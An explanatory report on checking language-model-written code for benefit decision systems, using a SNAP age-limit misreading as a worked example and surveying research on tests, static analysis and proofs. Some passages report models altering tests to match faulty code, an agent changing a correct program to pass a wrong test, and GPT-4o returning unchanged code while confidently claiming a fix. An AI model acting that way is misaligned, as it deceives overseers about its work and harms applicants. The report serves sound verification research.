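# Checking code written by language models before it decides cases: tests, static analysis, review and the problem of misread rules

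## How code written by a language model is checked before it decides cases

A decision system is software whose output determines or influences a decision about a person, a firm or a transaction. Welfare agencies use such software to work out who qualifies for food assistance and how much each household gets, and tax authorities use it to compute what a taxpayer owes. The rules it applies are written in prose in statutes, regulations and policy manuals, and somebody has to translate them into code. For decades, programmers at agencies or contractors did this. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do it instead.

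Whether a person or a language model writes the program, an agency wants some assurance that it is correct before it denies anyone's claim. Software engineers ordinarily check a program by running it on test cases, analysing its code with software tools, proving mathematically that it meets a specification, or reading it. These checks are good at finding places where a program does something its author did not intend. A program that applies written rules can also contain a misreading, where it does exactly what its author intended but the author misunderstood the rule. A misreading can pass all four checks, as a single number in the rules for US food assistance shows.

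### From policy text to a running program

Someone gives a language model the policy text and a prompt describing the program's inputs and outputs, and the model returns source code. The code then goes into a larger system, where it runs without the model. When an applicant's age and income arrive, the program processes them by comparing numbers.

*AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published by Digital Government Hub, describes Georgetown University experiments with several ways of using a language model to turn policy into code. "Rules as code" means versions of laws or policies that a computer can execute, though the OECD definition quoted in the paper reserves the term for official versions. The experiments ran from June 2024 to February 2025 and covered seven states' policies on Medicaid, which provides health coverage to people with low incomes, and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program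 (SNAP), once known as food stamps. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the code. Newer models have far surpassed it, but the designs are still worth knowing because they differ in how much of the intermediate work they put in writing.

The simplest design gave the model a policy excerpt and a plain request for code. The second added detailed instructions aimed at the faults of the first attempt. In the third, the model summarised the excerpt, turned the summary into pseudocode (the program's logic in plain language), and then turned the pseudocode into code. The second design worked best. The third produced code that did not run, and the researchers warned that errors at each step need to be caught before the next step begins. In a separate experiment, the model filled in a template of rules, with blanks for things like income limits, which could later serve as a basis for code. Without the policy documents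 to draw on, it got none of the numerical income and asset limits right.

A program that runs without the language model that wrote it gives the same answer to the same facts, and an auditor can read it. But it repeats its errors just as consistently. If the program contains the wrong age limit, it mistreats everyone the error affects until somebody corrects it, whereas a caseworker who misremembers the limit mistreats only their own applicants.

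### Three steps, three kinds of error

The Georgetown chain shows intermediate stages that exist even when nobody writes them down. To turn a rule into a program, an author has to interpret the rule, decide what the program must do, and write code that does it. Each of these steps can go wrong separately.

SNAP has special provisions for households with a member who is "60 years of age or older". One author might see the word "elderly" elsewhere in the rules, assume it means 65, and so misunderstand the rule. Another might understand the rule but write a specification, a statement of what the code must do, that covers "applicants over 60". This leaves out people who are exactly 60 and household members other than the applicant. A third might have a correct specification but type `age > 60` instead of `age >= 60`.

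When a language model writes the code, the earlier steps often leave little trace. Whether or not the model understands a rule as a lawyer does, its code reflects some interpretation of that rule, and any accompanying comments, variable names and summaries may well follow the same interpretation. The prompt is frequently the only specification. If the person who wrote it put in the wrong age, that person misread the rule and the model merely carried out the misreading.

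Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system does what its specification requires, from validation, which is checking that the specification was the right one. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 wording, in which validation is "am I building the right product?" and verification is "am I building the product right?" NASA's software handbook makes the same distinction, and its account of validating requirements includes confirming with stakeholders that the requirements are correct, complete, clear and consistent. For a benefits program, verification covers the step from specification to code, and validation covers everything before that, including the reading of the law.

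### What each check compares the code with

A unit test is a small program that runs one part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. The source of the expected answer is called the test oracle, and it can be a person, a specification, an older system or another piece of code. Passing the tests therefore shows only that the code agrees with the oracle on the inputs tested.

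Nobody can test every input, so engineers use criteria to judge whether a set of tests is thorough. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual ones. Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement in the program. Branch coverage requires every decision in the code to come out both ways at least once. Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than", and counts how many of the altered programs, called mutants, the tests "kill". A test kills a mutant when the mutant's outcome differs from that of the original program. Mutants are therefore compared with the original program whether or not that program applies the law correctly.

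Static analysis uses software to examine code without running it. A type checker confirms that the code never uses, say, text where it needs a number. Linters look for untidy or suspicious constructions, and security scanners look for known weaknesses. These tools compare the code with the rules of the programming language, declarations written by the code's author and catalogues of patterns. None of these sources contains SNAP's age limit, so the tools can't detect that the code has the limit wrong.

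A formal proof is a mathematical argument that code satisfies a formal specification, and a computer can usually check it. A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only one. How much a proof guarantees in practice depends on the tools and on what the specification includes, but it can only show that the code matches the specification.

The last check is manual review, in which a person reads the code and compares it with whatever is at hand, which may be the prompt, a design document, their memory of how the program works, or the regulation itself. Of the four checks, this one most easily brings in the law even when nobody planned for it, because a reviewer can always look up the rule. The Georgetown team said one possible benefit of generated code is that people could review logic and code instead of writing programs, so much may depend on whether reviewers look up the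 rule.

### A worked example: the age limit in SNAP

SNAP normally applies two income tests. A household's gross income, which is its countable income before deductions, may not exceed 130 percent of the federal poverty level. Its net income, which is what remains after deductions, may not exceed 100 percent. The opening paragraph of eCFR's *§ 273.9 Income and deductions*, the online text of the federal regulation, exempts households with an elderly or disabled member from the gross test. The term "elderly or disabled member" is defined in another part of the same title. eCFR's *§ 271.2 Definitions* lists eleven ways to qualify, and the first is to be 60 or older. The other ten concern disability, through benefits, pensions and veterans' status. They don't apply in the example, where the person lives alone and has no disability.

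Now suppose that a language model, asked to write this part of the program, puts the age at 65. This would be an easy mistake to make. CalFresh Guide's *How elderly and disabled are defined*, a legal guide to SNAP in California, calls "elderly" a term of art, so the word's everyday meaning is no help. The number 65 also appears in other SNAP rules. Tennessee Justice Center's *SNAP Guide for Seniors* lists the special income rules for people aged 60 and over directly above a simplified application procedure for people aged 65 and over. A 2025 statute has since extended a work-related time limit on benefits to people aged up to 64, so the limit no longer applies to adults once they turn 65. Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025), a memorandum to the states about that change, says explicitly that "elderly" still means 60 or older.

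In the programming language Python, the faulty code could look like this:

```python
ELDERLY_AGE = 65

def must_pass_gross_test(age: int) -> bool:
    if age >= ELDERLY_AGE:
        return False
    return True
```

The code compiles, and a type checker reports no problem because the function takes a whole number and returns true or false, as declared. A linter might have flagged the bare 65 in the comparison, but giving the number a name clears that warning without correcting the error.

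The first two unit tests use ages 30 and 70. By law, a 30-year-old must pass the gross test and a 70-year-old is exempt, and the program gives both answers. Together the two tests execute every statement and take both branches of the decision, so statement and branch coverage are both 100 percent.

Tests at 30 and 70 are so far from the limit that they show little about where it is. In mutation testing, moving the limit from 65 to 64 or 66, or changing `>=` to `>`, leaves the answers at 30 and 70 unchanged, so all three mutants survive. The standard remedy is to test on both sides of the boundary. A careful engineer, or the model, therefore adds tests at 64 and 65 and takes the expected answers from the limit in the code, which applies the gross test at 64 but not at 65.

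The table shows what happens to each version of the program. The last column is for a test at age 62 that nobody has written yet, and its expected answer comes from the regulation.

| Version of the program | Age 30, expect "applies" | Age 70, expect "exempt" | Age 64, expect "applies" | Age 65, expect "exempt" | Age 62, expect "exempt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or older (the model's code) | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
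| Over 65 | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
| 64 or older | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | **fail** |
| 66 or older | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
| 60 or older (the regulation) | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |

With four tests in place, every small change to the boundary makes some test fail, so the suite is excellent by the usual measures. But the bottom row shows that the correct program also fails, at age 64, because the added tests enforce the wrong limit. If a caseworker later notices the mistake and a programmer changes 65 to 60, the test suite will flag the correction as an error, and whoever reads the report will have to decide whether the tests or the new number is right.

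Hamidi and colleagues' distinction between triggering a fault and detecting it describes the test at 64 exactly. A test triggers a fault when the faulty program gives a different output from the correct one. Here that happens only at ages 60 to 64, so the tests at 30, 65 and 70 could not have triggered anything. The test at 64 does: the program applies the gross test to someone whom the law exempts. To detect the fault, though, the output must also differ from the expected answer, and the expected answer contains the same mistake. In the symbols of Hamidi and colleagues, for a fault f and a test t,

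detected(f, t) ⟺ triggered(f, t) and output(f, t) ≠ oracle(t).

If the oracle copies what the program does, the second condition is false for every t. Testing every age from 0 to 120 would then detect nothing. Choosing 62 as an input would not have helped if the expected answer came from the code.

A formal proof also misses this misreading if the specification contains it. Suppose the specification states that, for every age, the gross test applies if and only if the age is below 65. The proof has two cases. The function returns false if the age is 65 or more and true if it is less, as the specification requires. The proof is valid and covers infinitely many ages, while the tests covered four. If the specification had used 60 instead, the proof would have failed, with any age from 60 to 64 as a counterexample.

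A reviewer who compares the code with the prompt, or with a summary that says "elderly (65+)", will also find that everything matches. To see the problem, the reviewer needs to consult the regulation or have a working knowledge of SNAP.

The test in the last column exposes the error. Its expected answer comes from section 271.2, under which a person of 62 is elderly and so exempt from the gross income test. The program returns the opposite answer, so the test fails. Any age from 60 to 64 would have exposed the error, but for someone who has the regulation, 59 and 60 are a better pair because they also check that the corrected program uses the right age boundary.

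### What the wrong limit costs

The effect of the error depends on the household. For example, a woman of 62 might live alone in one of the 48 contiguous states on a pension of $1,800 a month, and pay $1,300 for rent and utilities and $235 for medical care and health insurance. USDA's *SNAP* (2026), a Department of Agriculture memorandum, lists a gross limit of $1,729 and a net limit of $1,330 for one person from October 2026 to September 2027. The faulty program denies her application because $1,800 is above $1,729.

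Under the actual rule her gross income does not matter, and the agency computes her net income. The Food and Nutrition Administration (FNA), formerly the Food and Nutrition Service, sets out the method. The agency subtracts a standard deduction ($217 for her), then medical costs above $35, which only elderly or disabled members may deduct, and then whatever part of her shelter costs exceeds half of the remaining income. Her benefit is the maximum for one person, $306, minus 30 percent of her net income. She should have received $73 a month, or $876 over a year (first column of figures below), but she gets nothing.

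The other two columns show the same woman with $100 less in pension. At $1,700 she is under the gross limit, so wrongly losing her exemption from it would not by itself harm her. But well-organised code defines "elderly" once and uses that definition everywhere, so the wrong age also takes away her medical deduction.

| Monthly amounts | Pension $1,800, limit of 60 | Pension $1,700, limit of 60 | Pension $1,700, limit of 65 |
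|---|---|---|---|
| Income after standard deduction | $1,583.00 | $1,483.00 | $1,483.00 |
| After medical deduction | $1,383.00 | $1,283.00 | $1,483.00 |
| Shelter costs above half of that | $608.50 | $658.50 | $558.50 |
| Net income | $774.50 | $624.50 | $924.50 |
| 30 percent of net income, rounded up | $233 | $188 | $278 |
| Benefit | $73 | $118 | $28 |

Here the program approves her but pays $28 instead of $118. This is arguably worse than a denial, because an approval gives her less reason to suspect a mistake. The same definition also affects the shelter deduction, which is capped at $769 for households without an elderly or disabled member, and the asset limit, which USDA sets at $3,000 for those households instead of $4,750. A 62-year-old with $4,000 in savings could therefore lose eligibility because of her assets too.

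Many households never face the federal gross income test, because they qualify through "broad-based categorical eligibility", which lets a state align SNAP's income and asset limits with those of programs that it funds from its federal welfare grant. CBPP, a Washington think tank, counts 46 states that have adopted it in *SNAP's "Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility" Supports Working Families*. In such a state, the woman with $1,800 in the first case may well be found eligible. The faulty program would still deny her the medical deduction, so her computed benefit would fall below zero and she would receive the $25 minimum for small households instead of $73. Kim (2026), in *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP*, describes a federal proposal to restrict this route, which would leave more households subject to the ordinary test and to whatever age limit the program contains.

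She can ask for a fair hearing within 90 days of the decision, according to FNA. Somebody may then compare her case with the regulation, which none of the four checks did.

### Every check is relative to a reference

The example uses one constant, but the same reasoning applies to more complex rules. Let c(x) be the code's answer in case x, r(x) the answer given by the reference it is checked against, and l(x) the answer the law requires. A passed test establishes that c(x) = r(x) for one x, and a successful proof establishes it for every x that the specification covers. Neither compares c(x) or r(x) with l(x). Agreement with the reference therefore shows that the code is right only if the reference is right. If both contain the same error, the check still passes.

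More tests, higher coverage and stronger proofs all enlarge the set of cases on which c and r are known to agree, but they don't bring r closer to l. A proof over all ages therefore could not do what a single test at 62 did.

A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is right, a problem that predates language models. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked whether proving programs correct would make it safe to let computers launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, and concluded that it would not. One of his cases was an American warning system that mistook the rising moon for incoming missiles in 1960. In a passage that Ladkin quotes, Smith observes that designers first formulate a model of the problem they want a computer to solve. A proof can connect the program to that model, but whether the model fits the world is a separate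 question. Ladkin calls Smith's conclusion drastic, and perhaps it is as a verdict on proof in general, because proofs do remove a whole class of errors. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made the narrower claim, in a column that the blogger egdaylight excerpts, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She also held that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. The specification for a benefits rule is easier to check than one for a missile radar because it has to fit a written text that anyone can consult, but someone still has to consult it.

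A fair objection to the example is that competent testers derive expected answers from the requirements, not from the code. This convention offers some protection when people do the work, particularly when the tester and the programmer are different people who read the rule separately. It offers less protection with models. Hamidi and colleagues cite recent studies in which language models, when producing expected answers, followed the existing code rather than the specification. Hiding the code and having the model work from the task description alone guards against mistakes in turning the specification into code. It does not help if the description itself says 65, or if the model takes "elderly" to mean 65 both when writing the code and when producing the expected answers, as the same model reading the same words could easily do.

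The expected answers in a test also depend on someone's interpretation of the regulation. A person read "60 years of age or older" and wrote "exempt" next to 62, so no check compares the code with the law directly. This hardly matters for that phrase, because competent readers will agree about a 62-year-old, but other rules allow several defensible readings. The expected answers should therefore come from a reader whose mistakes differ from those in the code. Recording the source next to each answer lets another person check that reading independently. The Digital Government Hub report suggests requiring the model to give a reference for each rule it generates. Someone who has never seen the program can check a test that reads "62, exempt, 7 CFR 271.2" in a minute, and can just as quickly find that "64, not exempt, 7 CFR 271.2" is wrong.

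## Experiments on unit tests

In the SNAP example, the test at age 64 reached a case the program got wrong, but the test still passed because its expected answer contained the same mistake. Several groups have measured how often this happens when language models write both the program and the tests. In the most direct measurement, from September 2026, the tests reached about a third of the faults and detected one or two in a hundred. These faults were unusually hard, so it matters how the researchers picked them.

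### Collecting faulty programs

Hamidi and colleagues took their tasks from four benchmarks, which are public sets of programming exercises with correct solutions. HumanEval+ and MBPP contain short exercises, BigCodeBench contains tasks that require programs to use many software libraries, and NaturalCodeBench contains tasks that resemble everyday requests. Five models wrote the programs: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Most of these are small, cheap models. Each model attempted every task ten times from the original description and ten times from a version with ambiguities, gaps or similar flaws, which produced 233,300 programs in total.

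The researchers looked for the faulty programs by having a language model write extra tests aimed at differences between each program and the benchmark's own solution. They compared the two outputs directly, so a wrong expected answer in a test could not mislead them. The outputs of 73,785 programs differed from the solution's on at least one input.

They then scored each fault f by the share of tests in a set T that made it show:

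difficulty(f, T) = 1 − (number of tests in T that trigger f) / (number of tests in T).

A program that fails every test scores 0, and one that fails one test in a hundred scores 0.99. The researchers discarded 43,272 programs that scored below 0.75. From the remaining 30,513, they kept only the hardest fault for each model and task, which left 6,066.

Most faults in the full pool were therefore easy to catch for someone who had the correct program to compare with. The discarded programs make up 59 percent of the pool, and ten tests drawn at random would trigger any one of their faults at least 94 percent of the time. The experiment did not measure how many of these faults the models' own expected answers would have caught. The low detection rates below cover only the remaining, harder faults, so they do not show how often faults in model-written programs go undetected in general.

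A test suite's score can depend heavily on which faulty programs it is run against. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, ran tests written by Claude Sonnet 4, in its thinking mode, on wrong answers to 100 contest problems. Tests written by one method rejected nearly all the wrong programs in an unfiltered collection, but only a little over half in a set the researchers picked for variety. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, found a similar gap. With 20 inputs per problem, the open model Qwen3-32B exposed 95.7 percent of a large pool of wrong submissions. When asked for one input that would break a particular program, it succeeded 43.8 percent of the time, the best result among 19 models. Two experienced contest programmers managed 93.3 percent on a sample of 20 problems.

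### Triggered but not detected

Let p be the correct program and output(f, t) what the faulty program returns on test t. Hamidi and colleagues define triggering as

triggered(f, t) ⟺ output(f, t) ≠ output(p, t).

Detection, as before, also requires a wrong output that differs from the test's expected answer. A set of tests triggers or detects a fault if at least one of its tests does. For a collection of faults F, the two rates are

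fault triggering rate = (faults in F that the tests trigger) / (all faults in F),

fault detection rate = (faults in F that the tests detect) / (all faults in F).

The second can never exceed the first, and with perfect expected answers they would be equal.

The researchers had a model write a pool of tests, then assembled smaller suites from it. They drew tests at random and kept each one only if it raised the chosen measure, which was statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. They stopped when the suite matched the whole pool on that measure, and repeated the process 100 times for each fault. The table gives averages over the twenty combinations of model and benchmark.

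| Measure used to choose the tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

Triggering varied widely around the averages, from about 6 percent to 81 percent, but detection never got above 11 percent in any combination. None of the three measures was consistently the best. For a given number of tests, choosing them by coverage or mutation score did only slightly better than picking at random. Full coverage is very weak evidence that a generated test suite would catch a fault of this kind.

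The tool that wrote the tests explains much of why there were so few detections, even though the inputs were often good enough. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) describes how it works. The tool shows the model the code and asks for tests that cover all of it, then runs those tests and sends any errors back to the model for up to five rounds of repair.

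Suppose a function should return 10 but a fault makes it return 9. A model that reads the code to work out the expected answer will write 9, and the test will pass. If the model writes 10 instead, the test fails and the tool reports the failure as something to fix. The simplest fix is to change 10 to 9, after which the test passes with the wrong answer. Hamidi and colleagues ran the tool with its default settings, so the repair rounds probably removed some correct answers that the model had first written.

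Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, counted the tests that go wrong in this way. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three open-source projects, SciPy (scientific computing), pandas (data analysis) and Qiskit (quantum computing). They used only faults that the project's own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of its tests were "fault-enforcing", which means they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed the fault. Most of the others had the same result on both versions.

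After several later changes to the project, 83 to 91 percent of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. Each one raises a false alarm when somebody corrects the fault, as the SNAP test at 64 does. The faults were artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary mistakes. But in all three projects, the generated tests enforced a fault more often than they exposed it.

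### Hiding the code from the test writer

If models copy their answers from the code, hiding the code is an obvious remedy. Hamidi and colleagues took inputs known to trigger a fault, gave a model the task description without the program, and asked it to write the expected answers again. For suites chosen by mutation score, average detection rose from just under 2 percent to just over 8 percent. The researchers report this as an improvement of about 6.6 percent, meaning percentage points. The best case was GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, which rose from 1 percent to 28.6 percent, but one combination of model and benchmark got worse.

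The gain was modest, and detection did not change at all for the suites chosen by statement or branch coverage. The researchers explain that the procedure replaces the expected answers and leaves the inputs alone, but this seems incomplete, because the same is true of the suites that improved. Although the model was given an input on which the program was certainly wrong and a description of what the program should do, the new tests detected only about a quarter of the faults that the suites triggered. The model may have misread the description in some of the missed cases, and in others the tests may never have run properly.

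Results from smaller studies differ. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models business requirements without the code and had them write expected answers for ten real bugs in a Java library. The answers followed the requirements more closely than they followed the faulty program. However, Ma had written each requirement by looking at how developers fixed the bug, so the text already pointed to the behaviour in question, a hint that an agency's programmer would not have. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026), by contrast, models exposed bugs more reliably when they saw more of the code, including the faulty part. Perhaps the surrounding code gave clues about what the faulty function was for.

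*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) treats a misreading shared by the programmer and the test writer as a common-mode failure, the engineering term for components failing together from the same cause. Having a separate copy of the model write the tests without seeing the code removes one shared cause. The two copies still have the same training data, and whether a different model needs to write the tests is an open question.

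### Models that pass their own tests

A model's program can pass the model's own tests even when both are wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, using a benchmark called TCGBench. It contains 1,840 programming contest problems, each with about 37 wrong solutions that people had submitted. DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen2.5 each wrote 50 tests per problem, with expected answers.

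Few of these tests were valid, meaning that the correct solution passed them. The valid tests often rejected fewer than 60 percent of the wrong solutions, and they rejected every wrong solution for fewer than one problem in ten. Yet the models' solutions easily passed the tests the models had written. Where contest organisers had published official tests, the solutions did substantially better on the models' tests than on the official ones.

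Writing more tests helps up to a point. The history of the benchmarks shows how much it can help: HumanEval began with an average of 7.7 tests per problem and MBPP with three. When the EvalPlus project supplied 80 times as many, the pass rate dropped by 15 percent, because programs that had counted as correct turned out to fail on inputs nobody had tried. But Ma and colleagues also explain why the benefit runs out. Suppose that a single test detects an error with average probability p, and that the tests' successes have an average correlation of ρ. Then n tests are worth only about

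n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and the chance that at least one of them detects the error is roughly 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and stops there. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, for example, 100 tests detect the error about 83 percent of the time and 1,000 tests about 87 percent, and no number of tests gets past 88 percent. At ρ = 1, a thousand tests are worth one.

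The formula is an approximation, and the researchers applied it to random inputs whose expected answers came from a correct program. A shared misreading is a more extreme case, because every test that relies on it fails in the same place.

Many generated tests are unusable. Konstantinou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B write tests for 393 classes, or units of code, in six Java projects. About 80 percent of the tests compiled, but only 56 to 59 percent compiled and passed. Wrong expected answers seemed to be the main reason compiled tests failed, though some failed because the model had set up a poor stand-in for an external system.

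The researchers discarded the failing tests before measuring coverage, as such tools usually do. This makes sense when the existing code is correct, but if the code is wrong, it may remove the only test that expects the right answer.

Writing unit tests is much easier when a correct program is available to supply the expected answers. In the main experiment of Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 36 percent of the wrong programs with the best method that lacked a correct program, and 63 percent with the best method that had one. These methods also differ in how they choose inputs, so the correct program may not account for the whole difference. An agency automating a rule for the first time has no such program and must use the weaker methods, unless it trusts an older system to supply the answers.

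### Results with 2026 models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or more than a year old. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in October 2026, running them as agents that can execute commands and edit files on their own. The benchmark covers 165 open-source applications, each with a detailed written specification. In one task the agent wrote a full test suite from the specification alone, and in the other it wrote the application. To grade the test suites, the researchers made an average of 74 altered versions of each application, each violating a single requirement.

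| Model | Tests with correct expected behaviour | Planted faults caught | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

Hamidi and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The expected answers were mostly right, but the tests fell short because they left too many requirements untested. In one case, the specification required a command to accept several file paths. GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one path and so missed a fault that made the program ignore the second. Access to the correct program did not improve the agents' scores, which also suggests that the expected answers were not what limited the scores.

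Two features of the design probably explain the difference. The agents never saw a faulty program, so they had no wrong behaviour to copy. They also worked from unusually clear text, because the researchers kept revising each specification until it caused fewer than 5 percent of the failures among the generated tests. Strong models can evidently derive correct answers from a clear description, which is encouraging for a rule as plain as "60 years of age or older". However, the revisions removed the kinds of ambiguities and contradictions that remain in statutes. The agents also tended to catch fewer faults when the specification was longer, so they may struggle with policy manuals.

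One way to avoid skipping requirements is to number them and write a test for each. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) compares this approach with giving a tester only an informal description of the task and an instruction to cover the edge cases. As its title indicates, the paper attributes the tests' effectiveness to the written rules. The method would suit regulations, which often come in numbered paragraphs, but a tester who writes a test for every paragraph can still misread any of them.

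Recent coding agents also still write wrong programs that pass their own tests. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent writes tests and code together and revises both. Most of its failures were programs that passed its own tests but failed tests it had not seen. Sometimes the agent changed a correct program to satisfy a wrong test. *Done, But Still Working* (November 2026) covers 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B tried to fix software and got a first passing test. When the agent had run the part of the project's test suite where the hidden grading tests belonged, its fix was right 72 percent of the time. When it had run only its own script, its fix was right 60 percent of the time, but there were only about 45 such runs.

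### Fixes that pass the project's tests

In the next study, people wrote the tests, and wrong code still passed them. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used 212 commits, or recorded changes, from eight open-source C projects. Of these, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added small features. GPT-4o, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder each received the developer's description of the change and the file it affected, and had one attempt to write the code. The researchers ran the projects' tests on the models' code, and two PhD students then inspected every patch by hand.

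GPT-4o's code passed the tests in 124 of the 157 cases where tests were available. In the seven projects that had tests, the inspectors judged only 60 of its patches correct, so at least 64 of the patches that passed, more than half, were wrong. The gap was widest for the video software FFmpeg, where all 56 patches with available tests passed but the inspectors accepted only 10 of the 75 patches that GPT-4o wrote.

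Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the existing tests don't check the new behaviour. In 15 of the 212 cases GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, once with a confident statement that the problem was fixed. Unchanged code passes every test it passed before. GPT-4o is an old model and a current one would get more of these fixes right, but the tests would still be missing. If an agency uses a model to implement an amended rule and the model leaves part of the old rule in place, the old tests will not detect the error.

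*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes similar cases among patches by more elaborate coding agents. One agent had to fix how a mathematics library creates a certain kind of object. It corrected one way of creating the object but did not change the underlying methods. The original tests used only the common ways, so the patch passed until the researchers added tests for the others.

### The known correct program

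All these experiments needed a standard of correctness to count faults, such as a benchmark's solution, a contest's official tests or the fix that developers accepted. Even in ordinary programming, that standard is not always reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a BigCodeBench task in which programs must produce a series with one entry for each day in a date range. The instructions state that the start and end dates are both inclusive, so 1 to 10 January naturally means ten entries. The benchmark's test required nine, and programs that returned ten failed.

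BigCodeBench supplied 3,925 of the 6,066 faults that Hamidi and colleagues studied, so some of those faults may be sensible readings of the task that the reference solution contradicts. Chong and colleagues found a similar case, in which the description of a new function said that it should return 0 for an invalid input. All three models followed the description, but the developers' own version returned −1.

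The tasks were also general programming tasks. Half of the programs that Hamidi and colleagues collected came from deliberately defective descriptions, so some of the faults may resemble misreadings more than slips, but the results do not separate these programs from the rest. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a situation closer to an agency's, in which code follows the request and passes the available tests but breaks a policy that nobody had written into the project, and the fault goes unnoticed until an expert in the subject sees it. Benefits policy is written down, but people may disagree about what it requires. Triggering is defined by comparing the faulty output with output(p, t), the output of the correct program p, and there may be no agreed p for a contested rule.

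The researchers who found the date problem fixed it by rewording the task to match the test, but an agency cannot reword a statute to match its program.

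## Static analysis, type checking and formal proof

Unlike unit tests, static analysis and formal proof don't need an expected answer for each case, so they can find errors that no tester would think to look for.

### How the tools reach a finding

A type checker starts from the author's declarations. In the SNAP example, the author declared that `age` is a whole number and that the function returns true or false. The checker parses the code into a tree and works up from the smallest parts. It finds that `age` and `ELDERLY_AGE` are both whole numbers, that comparing them gives true or false, and that both return statements fit the declaration. If an operation receives a type of value it can't accept, or the code calls a function that doesn't exist, the checker reports an error.

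A type checker works with kinds of value rather than particular values, so its result applies to every run of the program. It is more useful when the declared types are more specific. For example, if monthly and annual income have separate types, it can reject code that passes annual pay to a function that takes a monthly amount, but it can't determine which of the two the regulation requires.

A linter also parses the code, but then searches it for suspicious patterns. *STAAGENT* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SpotBugs, a bug finder for Java. Java can compute a "hash code" for any object, a whole number that may be as low as −2,147,483,648. The positive version is one more than Java's largest 32-bit integer, so taking the absolute value gives a negative result. SpotBugs reports any code that takes the absolute value of a hash code, whatever the program is for.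 Nnorom and colleagues also exposed 64 faulty rules in five widely used analysers by rewriting buggy programs without changing what they did, for instance by renaming a variable.

A data-flow scanner follows values through a program. *The Language of Security* (2026) describes how CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, converts code into a relational database and searches it with queries. A query for SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form, looks for a path from user input to a database command with no cleaning step in between. A benefits agency could write its own query to check that an applicant's nationality never reaches the calculation of the benefit amount. Someone at the agency would have to decide what the law permits, and the query would contain that person's interpretation.

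Ready-made checks mostly concern security. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that they repeatedly target well-known flaws such as SQL injection and buffer overflows. Only 11.8 percent of the tools were claimed to have found any exploitable vulnerability.

### What the tools find in model-written code

Compilers and type checkers catch many errors in generated code. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected programs that seven models, most of them small or fairly old, wrote in four languages. Of these programs, 52,669 did not compile and another 34,057 crashed when run. Typical mistakes were undeclared variables, missing imports and mismatched types. Rust, whose compiler is unusually strict, accounted for 23,416 of the compilation failures, against 9,953 for C++ on the same problems. The models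 may also know Rust less well. The study excluded programs that ran but gave wrong answers, because classifying those would have required working out what each program was meant to do.

Code that compiles can still be wrong. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a method that enforces type rules while the model is writing. The method cut compilation errors by more than half and also produced more correct programs. But *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that models produced significantly more correct programs when they wrote freely and had their code checked afterwards than when they wrote under the constraint.

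Security scanners miss many of the weaknesses they are built to find. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers read 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, each written for a task that invites one particular weakness. The weakness was present in 39 percent. CodeQL found about a third of the vulnerable programs, and two thirds of its warnings were correct. Semgrep, another scanner, found 54 percent, and about half of its warnings were correct. Semgrep passed 60 percent of all the programs as secure, close to the true figure of 61 percent, but many of the programs it passed were vulnerable.

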